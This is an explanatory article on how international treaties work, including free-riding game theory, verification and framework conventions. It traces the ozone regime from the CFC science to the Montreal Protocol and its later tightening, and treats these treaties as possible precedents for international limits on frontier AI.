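# Treaties on ozone-depleting chemicals, the law of the sea, and chemical and biological weapons as precedents for AI

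## How treaties on dangerous technologies work

Between 1967 and 1997, states negotiated four large sets of international rules on technologies or activities that no country could govern alone. The Vienna Convention (1985) and the Montreal Protocol (1987) deal with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) covers nearly every use of the ocean, from navigation to seabed mining. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) each ban a whole class of weapons. Political scientists use the term "regime" for such a treaty together with the organizations and habits that develop around it.

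Some of the four regimes have worked better than others, and parts of the same regime have sometimes had very different results. Researchers who want international limits on advanced artificial intelligence and those who doubt such limits could work both cite the regimes as precedents. Whether the precedents apply to AI depends on why states agreed to the treaties. Understanding that requires some knowledge of how treaties come about and why a state might prefer not to join one.

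### The life of a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists conventions, charters, protocols and agreements among the names in use, and much the same rules apply whatever a treaty is called. Most of those rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is separate from the Vienna convention on ozone.

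States first negotiate the treaty, which can take decades. Delegates then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. By default, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences work by consensus, which means the chair declares the text adopted if no delegation formally objects. This gives each delegation something close to a veto. If the text is instead put to a vote, the states that lose may never join the treaty, and they may include those whose participation matters most.

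In most large treaties, a state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, a formal step after adoption and signature that gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Adoption alone binds no state, but a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that did not sign can usually accede, with the same legal effect as ratifying. Some treaties let a state attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state alone, while others forbid reservations. The treaty must also enter into force, which typically happens once a set number of states have ratified it. States that have ratified or acceded are then parties, and all others are non-parties.

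The High Seas Treaty, an agreement under the law of the sea convention to protect marine life beyond national waters, recently went through all these stages. Governments adopted it in June 2023 after nearly two decades of talks and opened it for signature that September. It needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. UN Geneva's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) records Morocco and Sierra Leone as the 60th and 61st parties, both on the same day in September 2025. The treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026), so at least 62 signatories had not yet taken on its obligations.

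Treaties are hard to change. Under the default United Nations rules, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so some parties can remain under the old text while others follow the new one. This is a serious defect for a technology that changes every year, but negotiators can write a different rule into the treaty if they foresee the problem.

Leaving is easier if the treaty has an exit clause. Without one, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give the others twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the exit terms of earlier arms control and environmental treaties, including the biological weapons and ozone treaties. They mainly cover states that want to leave early, and none sets a test for when its purpose has been achieved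 and the whole treaty should lapse. For a cap on the computing power used to train an AI, Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The parties would need that time to stay ahead of an outsider who had started building one.

A serious breach by one party can also allow the others to stop complying. Normally the other parties must agree unanimously before they suspend or end the treaty. But if the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because few governments would go on destroying their weapons while a rival secretly rebuilt its own.

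### Framework conventions and protocols

Negotiators who cannot yet agree on specific duties sometimes divide the work in two. They first conclude a framework convention, a general treaty that sets up cooperation, and later add one or more protocols with the specific obligations. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, find three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. One kind sets the objectives. Another commits the parties in broad terms, for instance to take "measures" towards those objectives. The third creates the machinery for further talks, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. The ozone treaties are the textbook pair, with the 1985 convention as the framework and the 1987 protocol as the first set of actual limits. (Diplomats also use "protocol" more loosely. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, against the use of chemical and biological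 weapons in war, had no framework convention above it.)

A framework convention lets states with opposed interests sign something, keep talking in one forum, and put off the details until the science is clearer. However, their commitments often stay vague for a long time. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but its Kyoto Protocol did so only in 2005. The first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten years. Ozone was exceptionally fast, with the convention entering into force on 22 September 1988 and the protocol on 1 January 1989, so its timetable is a poor guide to how long the method normally takes. Villalobos and Maas also cite a more basic doubt from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, that states tend to settle for a framework because they are already deadlocked, and are still deadlocked when work on the protocol begins. For AI, Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid,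 with firm duties from the start wherever states already agree.

### Why states free ride

Under another default rule of international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A state can therefore stay outside a treaty and enjoy any benefits of the parties' restraint without restraining itself, which is called free riding.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to give up a harmful activity. A state loses 3 units by giving it up, but this also reduces a danger that both states face, and the reduction is worth 2 units to each. In each cell below, the first number is A's net result and the second is B's.

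| | B restrains | B does not restrain |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not restrain | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 1 by doing the same and 2 by carrying on. If B carries on, A loses 1 by showing restraint and gets 0 by carrying on. Whatever B does, A does better by carrying on. The same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. More generally, suppose a state loses *c* by showing restraint, and its restraint gives each of *N* states, itself included, a benefit *b*. The dilemma arises whenever *b* < *c* < *Nb*, because restraint then leaves the state that shows it worse off but the group as a whole better off.

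The dilemma ends if *c* falls below *b*, because a state then gains by giving the technology up whatever the others do. This may happen if a cheap substitute appears or if a weapon turns out to be of little military use.

Within a country, a court can hold both sides to an agreement, but no third party can do this for states. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty on a shared international problem has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating.

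### What a treaty can change

A treaty can change the payoffs. Suppose that every state that shows restraint also cuts off some trade with any state that does not, and that this lowers the outsider's payoff by 2. Free riding on a restrained partner now yields 0, and joining yields 1. The trade bans of the Montreal Protocol are the best-known attempt at this. But Barrett stresses that punishment usually hurts the punisher too, and a threat deters nobody if the state making it would rather not carry it out. As a result, cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest, because the penalties there would have to be harshest and are least believable. Payments to reluctant states also change the payoffs, and they can make a treaty acceptable to a country that would otherwise lose by it. However, they don't solve the enforcement problem, because something must still keep the payers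 paying.

States may also have a reason to cooperate if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two states in the table choose every year, and each vows never to restrain itself again once the other has cheated. Cheating then earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, while continued restraint earns 1 every year. A state that values next year's payoff at more than half of this year's should keep restraining itself. Barrett accepts this logic but doubts that states would keep the vow, because both would gain by forgiving a breach and starting again, and real treaty parties renegotiate all the time. When three or more states can renegotiate, full cooperation may be out of reach, and a weaker treaty may be the best available.

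A treaty can also supply information. The yearly version of the game works only if each state can see what the other did. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years instead of one, the cheat collects 2 units twice. A state must then value next year's payoff at more than about 71 per cent of this year's for honesty to be the better choice. Slow or doubtful detection can therefore make an agreement fail even when both sides want it.

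Treaties can also work by changing what states expect of each other. With the trade penalty in place, a state does better by joining if the other joins (1 against 0), but still does worse by joining alone (−1 against 0). Each state now wants to do what the other does, which makes this a coordination game, and both joining and both staying out can last. Clauses on entry into force help here. If the treaty binds neither state until both have ratified, neither risks restraining itself alone. Some scholars think that most international problems are of this easier kind. Barrett replies that joining a treaty can be a coordination game while the restraint it requires remains a prisoners' dilemma.

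### Dual-use technology, verification and compliance

Dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and military or harmful uses, are harder to govern by treaty. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, so negotiators cannot simply ban fermenters. An inspector who looks closely enough to tell the two uses apart may also see a company's trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared nuclear, chemical, biological and export control agreements and found that this tension between transparency and secrecy recurs.

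A party complies with a treaty when its actions match what it promised. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties comply. This evidence can come from states' own declarations, satellites, sensors or on-site inspectors.

A high compliance rate is weak evidence that a treaty works. States comply with most treaties most of the time, and Barrett gives two possible explanations. Governments may comply because of custom and fear for their reputations, or they may sign only treaties that require what they would have done anyway. Near-universal membership can mislead in the same way, since a treaty can attract every state by asking for very little. Barrett thinks participation is a harder problem than compliance. The worst a party can do is behave like a non-party, so a penalty strong enough to make states join will also deter them from cheating. This argument assumes that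 cheating can be detected. Where a weapons programme fits inside an ordinary laboratory, a state can join, enjoy the standing of a member and cheat in secret, which makes compliance the harder problem.

### Why the AI debate turns to these cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. There is no agreed way to set that boundary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, on danger, and on the computing power used in training.

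Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, often counted in arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a large amount of data, uses the most compute.

All four older regimes have had successes and failures, so both supporters and doubters of an AI treaty can cite them. For supporters, they show that rivals have accepted burdensome limits before, and they offer provisions to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, presents its mechanisms as "grounded in historical precedent". Doubters can point above all to the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which Wasil and colleagues note was exposed by defectors, not by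 the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections to the most popular precedent, among them that private actors are prominent in AI and that states disagree about how dangerous it is. Both objections apply equally to comparisons with chemical and biological weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more sympathetic to such comparisons, but it ties the ozone success to particular conditions, including scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries, and adds that AI moves faster and has more immediate competitive stakes. Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rest on light analogies and skip the details of treaty design.

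### Six questions for each case

One way to guard against that kind of cherry-picking is to ask the same questions about every regime, including the failures. Most of these questions correspond to something in the payoff table.

1. How well had scientists or governments established the harm? A state weighs the benefit it believes in, which may be far from the true one.
2. What did restraint cost, and did substitutes exist?
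3. Who held the technology? A bargain among five governments differs from one among a hundred, or one that also depends on private companies.
4. Could the parties check compliance, and soon enough to respond?
5. What did outsiders gain or lose by staying out?
6. Who led? Somebody has to move before the others' intentions are clear, and a powerful state or a large company that does so can change what everyone else expects.

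## Ozone, 1974 to 1987: from a disputed theory to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists at General Motors developed them around 1930 as refrigerants, and they seemed close to ideal because they were cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. By the early 1970s manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. CFCs had passed the usual industrial safety tests. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty that eventually restricted them, told the US Senate that nobody had considered what they might do thirty miles up (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

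### How chlorine destroys ozone

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of CFCs in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still there. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying rocket exhaust, calculated that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. The danger looked remote because scientists knew of very little free chlorine there.

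Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, then identified a source. In a 1974 paper in *Nature* they argued that CFCs are too stable to break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, as most gases do. CFCs therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. The destruction of ozone (O₃) then takes two steps:

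- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, producing more ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine. Because the chlorine acts as a catalyst and can repeat this cycle, a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and some for more than a century, so if governments waited for measurable harm before cutting emissions, the harm would continue long after emissions stopped.

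### Spray cans first

American companies began to abandon CFC sprays before their government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this threatened as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove the damage first. The United States banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, and several other countries did the same.

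These governments acted without a treaty because they gave up little by doing so. Manufacturers soon found other propellants, and Militello (2019) adds in *The Battle of Montreal* that governments often considered the benefits of CFC sprays trivial compared with the possible harm. In the payoff table, *c* had fallen below *b*. The United States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, and its ban was enough to level off world emissions for several years. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had more than offset the reduction in emissions.

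The ban also left American producers with a grievance, because they had too much factory capacity and could not raise prices, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

### Forecasts that kept moving

The case for controls beyond aerosols depended on how much ozone would be lost, and estimates varied widely. A newsletter on EJnet, a campaigning website, says that the US National Academy of Sciences forecast a loss of 7 per cent in its 1976 estimate and 16.5 per cent in its 1979 estimate. Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* reported that the academy then cut its forecast to perhaps half the 1979 figure, and Maxwell and Briscoe say that the reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered it to between 2 and 4 per cent. A much larger international assessment in 1986 raised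 the estimate to about 9 per cent if emissions stayed at their 1980 rate.

Haas (1992), in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons*, helps explain why the models were so unstable. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, but most models included about 150 or fewer. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about future emissions. Projected damage to health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Part of the dispute was therefore about future CFC sales, a question chemistry could not settle.

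### The Vienna Convention

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had worked on the issue since 1977. In 1983 Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group to press for international cuts, and the United States joined late that year. The group pointed to American industry as a model, and aerosol cuts were central to its plans. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, proposed instead that states add no new capacity to make CFCs. Each side would have had to change least under its own plan. The Toronto Group objected that a cap on capacity would cut emissions too little and would freeze market shares. In January 1985 it offered a combination of the two plans, which the EC, the Soviet Union and Japan rejected.

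Delegates from 43 countries met in Vienna that March and adopted the Vienna Convention on the 22nd. It obliges parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer and to share research and data. The delegates left out the proposed controls, so the convention limits no chemical. Twenty countries signed. Allen Wallis, a senior State Department official, wanted the United States to stay out because he saw the convention as a first step towards international regulation. In Militello's account, pressure from the private sector overcame his objection.

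Like many framework treaties, the Vienna Convention set no binding limits. But the conference also passed a separate resolution, proposed by the United States, that let UNEP reopen the deadlocked talks with the aim of a binding protocol in 1987.

### The ozone hole and the state of the evidence

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower in early spring than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this, and the scientists had hesitated to publish a finding that seemed so hard to believe. By Benedick's account, American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers were set to reject readings so far below the expected range.

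Benedick testified that, even after the discovery, scientists had proved little by the time states signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions. Nobody had found an increase in ultraviolet radiation at the earth's surface, and the few measurements showed a decrease. Most scientists still regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Firm evidence against CFCs came only after the signing.

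Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole influenced the talks. Militello, drawing on Benedick and Barrett, thinks its effect was negligible. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". The dates partly support Militello, since the Vienna conference had set the 1987 deadline two months before the British paper appeared. The hole also gave negotiators no figure for how deep the cuts should be. But it revived press and public attention, which had faded after the aerosol ban, and in 1986 the head of the EPA said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. The hole also made new American regulation look likely, which mattered a good deal to DuPont.

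### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It first responded to Molina and Rowland by arguing in Washington that waiting two or three years would be safe, and it helped pay for a university research programme that cost the industry between $3 million and $5 million. It also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, its spokesmen warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

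DuPont also looked for substitutes, spending some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend controls beyond aerosols, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist. The threat of new controls soon receded, as the academy's estimates fell and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding the research on substitutes, which Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

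In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had waited because it believed there was time for research, since the theory predicted only gradual depletion and world production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. By 1986, production was growing by several per cent a year. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the models with growing production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance, Kevin Fay, concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's managers agreed that production should not rise above its existing level. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international controls, and DuPont, which had been waiting for the Alliance to do so,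 announced its own change of policy.

The company could also expect to profit. CFC-11 and CFC-12, its main products, had earned little since the late 1970s. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could make them because they required difficult chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. But customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, and only governments could restrict the supply. A worldwide cap would begin to shift demand, since buyers in growing markets would not stay with a product that might run short. Most buyers could absorb the higher price. If CFCs made up 1 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator, a substitute at ten times the price would add only 9 per cent to the total.

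### Why the company moved

DuPont said it had acted on the scientific evidence. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its executives told Congress that, during that week, nobody had discussed the financial effect of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that there was little left to discuss, because the company had committed to substitutes in 1986.

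The record partly supports the company. Its scientists ran the models before it changed policy, and American chemical firms paid to keep the British Antarctic mission going when Britain's government, which opposed controls, withdrew its funding in 1985. But science alone does not explain DuPont's position in 1987. The company supported a protocol that would halve production while still saying publicly that the evidence justified a limit on production but no immediate reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute this support to DuPont's fear of a faster phase-out under American law that would not apply to its European competitors.

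Profit alone does not explain the timing either. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, when DuPont was organising resistance to the EPA. Maxwell and Briscoe also think European producers had the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes, but Atochem opposed the treaty to the end of the talks. The European firms did not face an agency like the EPA, which could legally regulate before harm was proven, and they still had a large export trade to protect. The threat of regulation at home seems to have given DuPont a reason to act on the possible gain from substitutes.

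Haas offers another explanation, based on more than 35 interviews. He describes an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials across several countries who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed for controls. They informed governments and companies, won over individuals and gained influence over some decision-making channels. By influencing the United States and DuPont in particular, they changed the situation for every other government and firm. This is compatible with much of what Maxwell and Briscoe found. DuPont had hired McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, in the early 1980s, and the company could hardly have foreseen regulation without people who understood why regulators were worried. However, Haas's account explains less well why European producers, who had access to the same international assessments, held out for longer. Expert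 agreement made the danger credible, but each company's response depended on its costs and the laws it faced.

### Washington, Brussels and the 1987 talks

In November 1986 the State Department set out the American position: a freeze on CFCs, then cuts of 20, 50 and 90 per cent on dates still to be negotiated, with trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. Formal talks opened in Geneva that December. In early 1987 some of Reagan's own officials tried to reverse the policy. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel argued that a treaty was worth little unless most producers joined, and that every country should bear the same burden. According to Benedick, opponents also claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed damaged their cause. Reagan sided with the State Department, which argued that without a treaty the EPA would have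 to regulate American industry alone.

Benedick blames the EC's resistance on its chemical companies, whose executives often sat on official delegations. American negotiators once found an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem letterhead. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated the article on controls, gives a different account in an oral history published by ADST. He saw the dispute as largely a trade contest between companies that were ready to sell substitutes and companies such as ICI that were not, made worse by hostility between Benedick and his counterpart in Brussels. The EC was also divided. A committee of the previous, current and next holders of its rotating presidency drafted its positions, and Haas notes that this committee could support stricter controls once Britain had left it.

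The Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1987) that experts from more than 30 countries agreed in principle at the end of April on a freeze in 1990 and a 20 per cent cut by 1992. The State Department and the EPA thought this too weak, because industry could achieve 20 per cent through recycling and conservation. They thought only a further cut of 30 per cent would push companies to develop substitutes. The EC, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed the further cut, and some American agencies wanted it to take effect only if the parties later voted for it. The State Department and the EPA wanted it to take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, took the second approach. It still left open whether the full cut would come after eight years or ten, and whether the protocol would cover halons, related chemicals used mainly in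 fire extinguishers.

### What to count

The delegations also had to decide whether to limit production or consumption. The Europeans wanted to limit production, which had a practical advantage because a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The Americans and most other delegations wanted to limit consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports. This is the supply left in a country, and officials can calculate it from factory output and trade figures without tracing individual products such as refrigerators and cans of foam.

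The choice mattered because Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. A producer that makes 100 units, exports 40 and imports none has a consumption of 60.

| Rule | Production | Exports | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Production halved, home market served first | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Consumption halved, exports unchanged | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Consumption halved, exports increased | 100 | 70 | 30 |
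| Both halved | 50 | 20 | 30 |

If only production is halved, the exporter can stop exporting and cut its own use by just a sixth. Its foreign customers then lose 40 of the 50 units cut. Reinstein thought this would have given the Europeans control of the world market, because they could always meet their own needs by selling less abroad.

A limit on consumption alone protects those customers but also leaves a gap. The producer in the table can halve its consumption and still make 100 units, as long as someone buys the other 70. If every country is a party, this cannot continue, because every importer has a limit too. If some countries are not parties, production can shift to serve them.

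Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner during the Geneva talks. The protocol would limit both production and consumption. In the table, a producer that uses its full allowance of 50 can sell only 30 at home and has to export the other 20, so supply to its domestic customers falls by the same share as its production. The compromise also let production move between countries, which the protocol calls "industrial rationalization". Chemical plants run badly below about 70 per cent of capacity, so companies cut output by closing whole plants and running the rest nearly full.

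Neither man could propose this compromise himself, because their instructions bound them to opposite positions. They asked a Swedish delegate to propose it, and each then promised to take it home as if the idea were new to him. The EC accepted it fairly easily. The EPA refused, and Reinstein got the compromise past its objections only during the final session in Montreal.

### The original controls

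The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) prints the treaty as states first signed it. The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, and set all limits as percentages of a party's 1986 level.

| From | Chemicals | Consumption limit | Production limit, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs | 100 | 110 |
| January 1992 | Halons | 100 | 110 |
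| July 1993 | CFCs | 80 | 90 |
| July 1998 | CFCs | 50 | 65 |

Parties could use the extra 10 or 15 points of production only to supply the basic needs of developing countries or to move production between parties. From 1998, this allowance let the exporter in the earlier example produce up to 65 units, consume 30 and export 35, nearly as many as before. From 1993, however, parties could no longer deduct exports to non-parties from their consumption, which closed much of the gap in the American formula.

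The limits applied to each group of chemicals as a whole. A party multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of the damage it does relative to CFC-11, and added up the results. CFC-12 had a value of 1.0 and CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, had 0.8. A country could therefore start its cuts wherever substitution was cheapest, for example by giving up 8 tonnes of CFC-12 to keep 10 tonnes of CFC-113. EC members could also meet their consumption limits jointly.

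The last cut, from 80 to 50 per cent, applied automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to stop it, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of all the parties' consumption. The protocol also restricted trade with non-parties and gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to comply.

No state had to begin alone, because the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Militello reads this as requiring ratification by the United States and either the EC or six other large consumers. The United States ratified in April 1988. The EC and Britain followed on 16 December, and the protocol entered into force on schedule two weeks later.

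## Ozone since 1987: how every state was brought in and kept in

When the Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989, China and India had not joined. Both had huge populations and few refrigerators, so their growing demand for CFCs could have cancelled the cuts made elsewhere. The controls were also weak and left out several chemicals that carry chlorine into the stratosphere. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and the parties had ended nearly all production of CFCs and halons. They relied mainly on a ban on trade with non-parties, extra time for developing countries, a fund to pay those countries' costs, and a quick way to tighten the limits.

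### The ban on trade with non-parties

Article 4 of the protocol covers trade with non-parties, first in the chemicals, then in goods that contain them, and finally in goods made using them. The 1987 wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, gave parties one year from entry into force to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty also could not export them to non-parties. The parties had three years to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and spray cans, and then had to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

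The last stage concerned goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. The parties had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that experts found a ban impracticable and the parties never adopted one.

Duncan Brack, who studied the trade provisions, says they had two aims. One was to get states to join by cutting non-members off from supplies and customers. The other was to stop CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more.

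The ban had to coexist with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which normally forbids import bans and requires members to treat one another's goods alike. GATT allows exceptions to protect health or conserve exhaustible natural resources, as long as a government does not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position. Article 4 helps meet that condition because, as Brack notes, a non-party escapes the restrictions if it submits data and the parties determine that it is keeping to the control schedules. The ban therefore depends on what a state does about the chemicals rather than on whether it has joined. A ban on goods made with CFCs would have been harder to defend, because many trade lawyers thought GATT forbade treating identical goods differently because of how factories made them. No government ever challenged the ozone measures before a trade panel,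 so the legal argument remains untested.

Later amendments extended the trade ban to newly listed chemicals, as the current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* shows. The usual treaty rules would have let a state accept the original protocol and ignore every amendment, but the extended ban penalized doing so. According to an official note from the Global Atmosphere Division, parties that failed to ratify the 1990 amendment or send in their data by a deadline in 1993 would count as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment had added, and would face the trade ban on them.

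### Time and money for developing countries

The ten-year grace period was open to any developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. The 1987 version, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, also allowed such a country to increase its consumption to that ceiling during the grace period. For India, which had roughly 800 million people at the time, the ceiling was about 240,000 tonnes a year, many times what it used. But a country that built up a CFC industry under this rule would later have to close it and buy substitutes, probably from the same Western companies that had sold CFCs. India and China said that industrialised countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

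In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised parties pay into it according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income. The Fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning costs beyond what a country would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator maker needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would soon have spent $400,000 replacing its old equipment, its incremental cost is $600,000. An executive committee with seven members from donor countries and seven from recipient countries decides what to pay. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs a majority in both groups, so neither group can control the money alone.

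The United States at first resisted the Fund because it might set a precedent for climate change, where the bills would be far larger. It accepted a text stating that the Fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. India obtained a clause recognising that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

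The timing suggests that the Fund's money mattered a good deal. Both countries had stayed out for years after the trade ban appeared in the treaty, and joined soon after the Fund was created. But staying out was also becoming more expensive. India made its own CFCs, so it had less to fear from losing supplies than from losing export customers, and the restrictions on products were about to begin. Because the Fund made joining cheaper at about the same time, the two effects are hard to separate.

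By 1997 the Fund had allocated more than $500 million, according to UNEP's *Ten years of the Protocol* (1997). Its projects had cut annual use of the chemicals by about 20,000 tonnes, and 87 developing countries had prepared plans to phase them out. Contributions to the Fund had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett.

### Tightening the limits

The parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an adjustment, which binds every party without new ratification. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, and since the London revision this majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new limit takes effect six months after formal notice, even for a party that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state must ratify.

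The parties used both methods in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows the controls on industrialised countries and omits small exemptions for essential uses.

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in the original treaty | Halve from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
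| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

Within five years, a plan to halve CFC use had become a plan to end it. The Copenhagen meeting also added methyl bromide, a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as less damaging substitutes for CFCs. A later Ozone Secretariat note gives HCFC phase-out dates of 2030 for industrialised countries and 2040 for developing ones. In 2007 the parties brought the HCFC schedule forward through another adjustment.

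Expert panels gave governments the confidence to move this fast. The protocol requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. One panel assesses the atmosphere, and another, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, studies where substitutes exist and how soon industries could adopt them. Hundreds of experts have contributed to the atmospheric panel's latest report, whose executive summary is out and whose full text is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

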